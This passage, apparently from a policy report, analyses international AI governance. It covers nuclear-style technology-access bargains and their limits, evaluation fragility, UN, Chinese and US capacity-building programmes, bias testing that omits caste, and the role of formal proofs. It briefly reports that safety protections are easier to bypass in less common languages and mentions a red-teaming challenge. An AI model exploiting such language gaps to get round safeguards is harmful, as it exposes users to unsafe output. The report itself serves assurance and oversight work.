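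Supporters can fairly reply that most countries already depend on a few foreign suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and recent American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment have covered dozens of countries. Under the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China could rewrite the agreement's terms alone, as the US Congress did for nuclear exports in 1978. This is better than having no agreement, but either country could still veto individual sales. States would be safer receiving things that no supplier can withdraw, such as trained people and published software.

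The leading states might also accept the restrictions and then fail to deliver the benefits. Hatz and her co-author think commitment is harder now than in 1953, because intense competition gives leading countries and companies a strong reason to put speed first. Promises that serve the giver's own interest, such as selling AI products abroad, are the most likely to be kept under this pressure. Training foreign inspectors doesn't serve that interest, so that promise needs firmer terms, such as money paid into a fund before the limits take effect. None of the three drafts has such terms, or a clause like the Montreal Protocol's, which delays proceedings against a country whose promised help was inadequate.

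### Why chips are not uranium

Many of these plans borrow from nuclear policy, as do proposals from the people who run AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the IAEA as a guide for governing AI, and that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on the same scale.

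The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has obvious faults, which Hatz collects from the literature. Nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies dominate AI. Software is hard to detect and changes quickly. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 gave governments a shared understanding of the nuclear danger, but they have no such shared understanding of the danger from AI.

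Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But they don't emit radiation, so inspectors would have more trouble finding hidden ones. The comparison also fails once a developer publishes a trained model, because anyone can then copy it. Baker, another researcher Hatz reviews, is more hopeful and thinks governments could reduce the problem to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons if they focus on chips and prepare the methods early.

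Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The comparison also gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers and shows that governments have seriously discussed radical ideas before. These are persuasive reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't justify copying a particular clause.

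The most damaging difference for a technology-access bargain is that AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade material. Nuclear suppliers can draw the line at low-enriched uranium, but Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious similar line and that reliably verifying the safety of an advanced system is still very difficult. A supplier therefore can't be sure which systems are safe to share, and a recipient can't easily prove that a refusal was unreasonable.

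Proofs might eventually help draw that line. If a developer could prove that a system stayed within a narrow specification, exporters would have a better reason to release it, provided the world model was sound. Software is easy to copy, which makes dangerous models hard to contain, but it also means that a proof checker or a library of definitions can be shared with a hundred more countries at almost no cost.

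Hatz and her co-author suggest basing the bargain on capabilities instead of hardware. Under "if-then commitments", developers could continue their work unless an evaluation showed that a system had reached a danger level agreed beforehand. The same method could determine which provers to share. Members might receive each new version of a prover until tests showed that it could find serious flaws in widely used software. After that, they could use it only under supervision.

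The tests are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how evaluators word their questions can significantly alter a model's results, and that the British government's AI institute has said evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A supplier that wanted to keep its best prover to itself could choose the wording that made the prover look most dangerous. Recipients would need their own evaluators present, with enough access to rerun the tests.

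## United Nations and other programmes to build AI assurance capacity

Poorer countries can already get some help assessing AI systems without signing any of the draft agreements that would limit AI. The United Nations, China, the United States and several smaller donors have made offers. Most of the large sums have only been proposed, and the help that has arrived is mainly training in testing and auditing.

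### The assurance divide

In February 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, published *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a detailed account by Dias of what these countries lack. It draws on desk research, consultations and interviews with 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The interviewees came from civil society groups, universities and assurance firms. Because they work in assurance, they may overrate how much of it a country needs, but they are well placed to describe what the work requires.

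Building assurance capacity takes computing power. Dias gives the example of HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University. Running it on 30 models cost $38,001 in fees for the closed models and took about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. A ministry running eight suitable processors day and night would need more than three months to test the open models. Few governments would test 30 models at once, but they would have to repeat the tests as new versions came out. Renting processors from Google's cloud costs between $500 and $64,000 a month, and only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI.

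Assessors also need to know machine learning, statistics, law and the field where the system will be used, and people with that training often leave for better pay abroad. Dias puts initial government funding for trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. In 2025, the United States' AI safety institute received $82 million, Britain's $65 million, the European Union's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million. These budgets don't cover exactly the same work, and salaries are lower in India, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap that large.

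Many countries also take no part in writing the rules for AI. A 2024 United Nations survey found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of AI safety institutes.

Weak local demand and fear of retaliation are two of the political obstacles. One interviewee said that the companies paying for assurance in developing countries are mostly those with foreign clients, because European law requires it. Common Criteria laboratories also lack demand in countries with few vendors. Governments may also fear retaliation if they require assurance. The EU's AI law drew threats of tariffs, and most developing countries could not withstand such pressure. An international proof requirement might help, since a supplier's government would find it awkward to punish a small state for applying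 a rule that both had signed.

Dias recommends that governments study their own risks to decide what needs assessing, choose methods that suit each risk, and invest in people and computing. She also recommends setting criteria in laws, guidelines or standards, and working with other countries. Where testing the system itself is too hard, she suggests starting with the developer's procedures, such as how it manages its training data. That is cheaper, but a developer with excellent procedures can still sell a system that fails in Kiswahili.

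### A bias test that left out caste

Developers often check language models for prejudice with a set of questions called BBQ. A question might describe an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi by phone, and ask who struggled with the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old man has shown a bias. BBQ covers nine kinds of prejudice, including age, race, religion and disability, but not caste, which is a common ground for discrimination in India.

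Dias describes how much work it took to adapt the test. Before they could test a model, evaluators in India had to go through the question templates by hand, removing some, changing others and adding new ones. Annotators confirmed that the templates made sense in an Indian setting. The team then machine-translated them into seven Indian languages, had human translators check the results, and developed new ways to score the answers.

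A formal specification can have the same gap. A proof that a bank's lending system treats applicants equally across BBQ's nine categories could be valid even if the system offered worse terms to people from lower castes. Adding "caste" to the specification would not be enough, because the bank may not record an applicant's caste and the system could infer it from a surname or an address. Someone would have to know which surnames and neighbourhoods indicate caste, and build that into the world model.

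In 2025, agencies from the European Union and eight countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, tested models in ten languages. They found weaker safeguards outside English and concluded that machine translation of test data was inadequate. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region, reached a similar view in November 2026. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some less common languages, and that test sets written with native speakers let a country see how a system performs for its own population.

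Local testers do part of the work that a proof requirement would need, even if they have never used a proof assistant. Tattle, an Indian civil society group, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and people affected by abuse to write about 1,000 test prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. A specification for a Hindi chatbot would have to start from the kind of knowledge these contributors have.

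### What the United Nations has set up

The General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A technology-access bargain depends on a difference like this, because each side can offer what the other wants more.

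The meeting produced no funding. Its co-chairs noted broad agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had called in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

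The Dialogue may be more useful for recognition than for funding. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the UN cannot bind the United States or China, but can help other countries agree on common evaluation methods. A developer in a poorer country could then show that it complied with several countries' rules without paying for a separate certificate in each. Costa Rica suggested starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories and tests in several languages by 2027. That would give AI products something like the recognition that IT products get under the Common Criteria. The Dialogue has little time to arrange this because its present mandate covers only one more meeting, in May 2027.

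The proposed Global Fund for AI would offer the most money. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the plan that Secretary-General António Guterres set out in July 2025. The fund would ensure that every country had a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. UN India reported that Guterres put the target at $3 billion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That is about what the Montreal Protocol's fund had spent or committed after many years of contributions from richer members.

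Dias, writing the same month, describes the Global Fund as being launched and wants assurance to be one of its main purposes. The fund was not yet at the launch stage by late November. In WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres says only that he had proposed such a fund, and no payment into it appears to have been reported. Its prospects are poor because contributions would be voluntary and, as Slodkowski (2026) notes in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, Washington has sharply cut its UN funding. Guterres, who has promoted the fund himself, also leaves office at the end of December.

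By the New Delhi summit, 14 countries had nominated institutions for a UN-supported network of training and research centres, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Zong (2026), in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, describes the network's launch in Geneva on 5 July, when institutions from countries such as Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Viet Nam signed a framework for working together. By November it had 27 centres in five regions. The launch announcement mentions priority projects but gives no budget. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026), Mehdi Snene, a UN adviser on digital technology, said the network had to produce measurable projects and could not exist just for the sake of networking.

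Barbados and the UN held a further summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. It called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of processors that several countries would share. Guterres wanted countries to be better able to test AI safety in their own conditions. A regional pool would suit that purpose well, because a small country needs many processors only occasionally. So far, both the pools and the investment have only been requested.

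The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a separate plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reported in October that implementation was beginning in five countries. The programme is meant to mobilise money from others, so its headline figure is a poor guide to how much it has in hand.

### What China and the United States are offering

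China has proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Members have still to build the organisation. China's planning agency also released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

In Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, made a proposal that came closer to assurance. It invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and facilities for evaluating AI models. This could save poorer countries much work, but the tests could reflect Chinese priorities, much as BBQ reflects American ones, unless those countries help write them.

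Fudan University in Shanghai led the preparations for the UN-supported network's interim secretariat. It has started a visiting scholars' programme on AI governance and supports a summer school for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India and South Africa. Both programmes are small but open to participants.

The company Alibaba may have made the most useful Chinese contribution to formal verification by releasing the open-weight model on which Zhang and colleagues built their prover for seL4. Governments can use both the model and the prover without joining any programme.

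The main American initiative, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that in July the State Department invited applications for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, at most $150 million in total. The grants would fund a system that records the origin of chip and mineral shipments and speeds them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama.

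This money is more certain than the UN fund's, because the United States is taking it from an existing programme. It would do little for assurance, though. Knowing a chip's route from the factory would help a state worried about tampering in transit, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw introduced at the factory or help anyone assess the software. At the Geneva meeting, the American delegate spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

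American companies have spent money too. Dias reports that Google invested $1 billion in Africa's digital economy over five years, partly in training, certification and research centres in Ghana and Nairobi.

### Smaller programmes that have delivered

The programmes that have delivered the most for assurance are much smaller. Dias describes several.

| Programme | Who ran it | What it delivered |
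|---|---|---|
| Training for Indonesian officials | AI Safety Asia, with government agencies | A two-day course for directorate-level officials and a four-day one for senior managers |
| Responsible AI Assessments | German development agency GIZ, the firm Eticas and regional experts | A method for assessing risk and ethics, tried in six settings in Africa and the Asia-Pacific |
| AI Assurance Pilot | Singapore's media regulator and AI Verify Foundation | Tests of 17 organisations' AI systems by 16 specialist firms |
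| Red Teaming Challenge | Singapore's government | Attempts to provoke harmful answers from AI models in several Asian languages |

A four-day course can teach an official which questions to ask a vendor, but it is too short to train an assessor and far too short to teach anyone to read a formal specification. The Singaporean pilot probably taught more, because its testers worked on real products and had to agree on what counted as an error. They found, for instance, that an error rate that is acceptable for a customer-service chatbot would be unacceptable in a clinic.

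### Formal methods and the word "proof"

None of these announcements mentions formal methods, proof assistants or training in either. The UN's fund would pay for skills in general, and a university in its network could teach formal methods without announcing it. Smaller schemes may also exist elsewhere. But none of these offers entitles a government to training places in formal verification.

Dias lists formal verification among the ways of assessing AI, but her advice on skills covers machine learning, software engineering, data protection and the social sciences, and does not mention logic. The closest training these programmes provide is in risk assessment and testing, such as the German method or the Singaporean pilot. ARIA, a British research funder, pays for proof tools, but its job does not include training assessors in poorer countries.

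When officials demand proof of safety, they sometimes don't mean a formal proof. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would have to prove that their systems were safe before children could use them. "We do not let medicine reach a child until it is proven safe," he said, as quoted in Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, adding that "we test every toy". Regulators judge medicines and toys by trials and laboratory tests, so he was asking for good evidence rather than mathematical proof. In the Security Council in November, he called for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), and nothing suggests that he meant mathematical proof there either.

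A speaker who compares AI safety to medicine may still mean a mathematical proof, since Tegmark and Omohundro want theorems and also compare their plan to drug approval. A country with a competent testing laboratory can take part in a treaty that uses "proof" to mean evidence, but it might be shut out of deploying its own systems if the treaty requires machine-checkable proofs. A government that supports the word in a political declaration could later find that negotiators had given it the stricter meaning, so it should ask for a definition early.

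### Testing first, or formal methods early

Capacity-building programmes have strong reasons to fund testing and auditing first. People in poorer countries are already using AI systems that nobody knows how to prove safe. India accounts for about 16% of ChatGPT's visitors and Brazil for about 6%, the largest shares after the United States. Testers can find faults in those systems this year, and much of the software they use is free, including Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore. Their work will be useful even if proofs about general-purpose AI turn out to be decades away, in which case specialists in proof might have little to do.

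A panel of UN scientists warned in its first report that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on, according to The Next Web (2026). A course in theorem proving would be of little use to countries that lack these abilities.

The main argument for starting formal methods early is that building the capacity takes years. Poland took more than four years to go from accepting Common Criteria certificates to issuing them, and that didn't require a team able to judge formal proofs about AI. A state that waited until a proof requirement was in force would spend the first few years accepting other countries' specifications. Those years might matter most, because later specifications would probably copy the early ones.

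Formal methods also need far less equipment than testing does. Lean and Isabelle are free, and a good laptop can rerun the seL4 proofs. Renting Google's most expensive processors costs $64,000 a month, or $768,000 a year. That would pay seven specialists for a year at $100,000 each, the rate assumed earlier for reviewers at a shared archive of proofs. Two specialists would cost India $200,000 a year, a tenth of the $2 million it first set aside for trust and safety, and probably less at local salaries. If the UN's fund ever reached $3 billion, 1% of it would pay for two reviewers in each of 150 countries for a year.

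By the time a student has spent five years learning to write proofs by hand, a downloaded model could do it better. Courses should therefore concentrate on reading definitions, questioning assumptions and checking the list of axioms behind a proof. These skills should take less time to learn than proving theorems, and they would be useful for ordinary software even if no AI treaty required a proof.

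For most countries, it makes sense to spend nearly all of the initial funding on testing and to add one or two people trained in formal methods to the same office. If the testers found that a lending system treats certain surnames badly, their colleagues could write a requirement that rules this out. A very small country could share the formal specialists with its neighbours, as long as it kept its own testers who spoke its languages.
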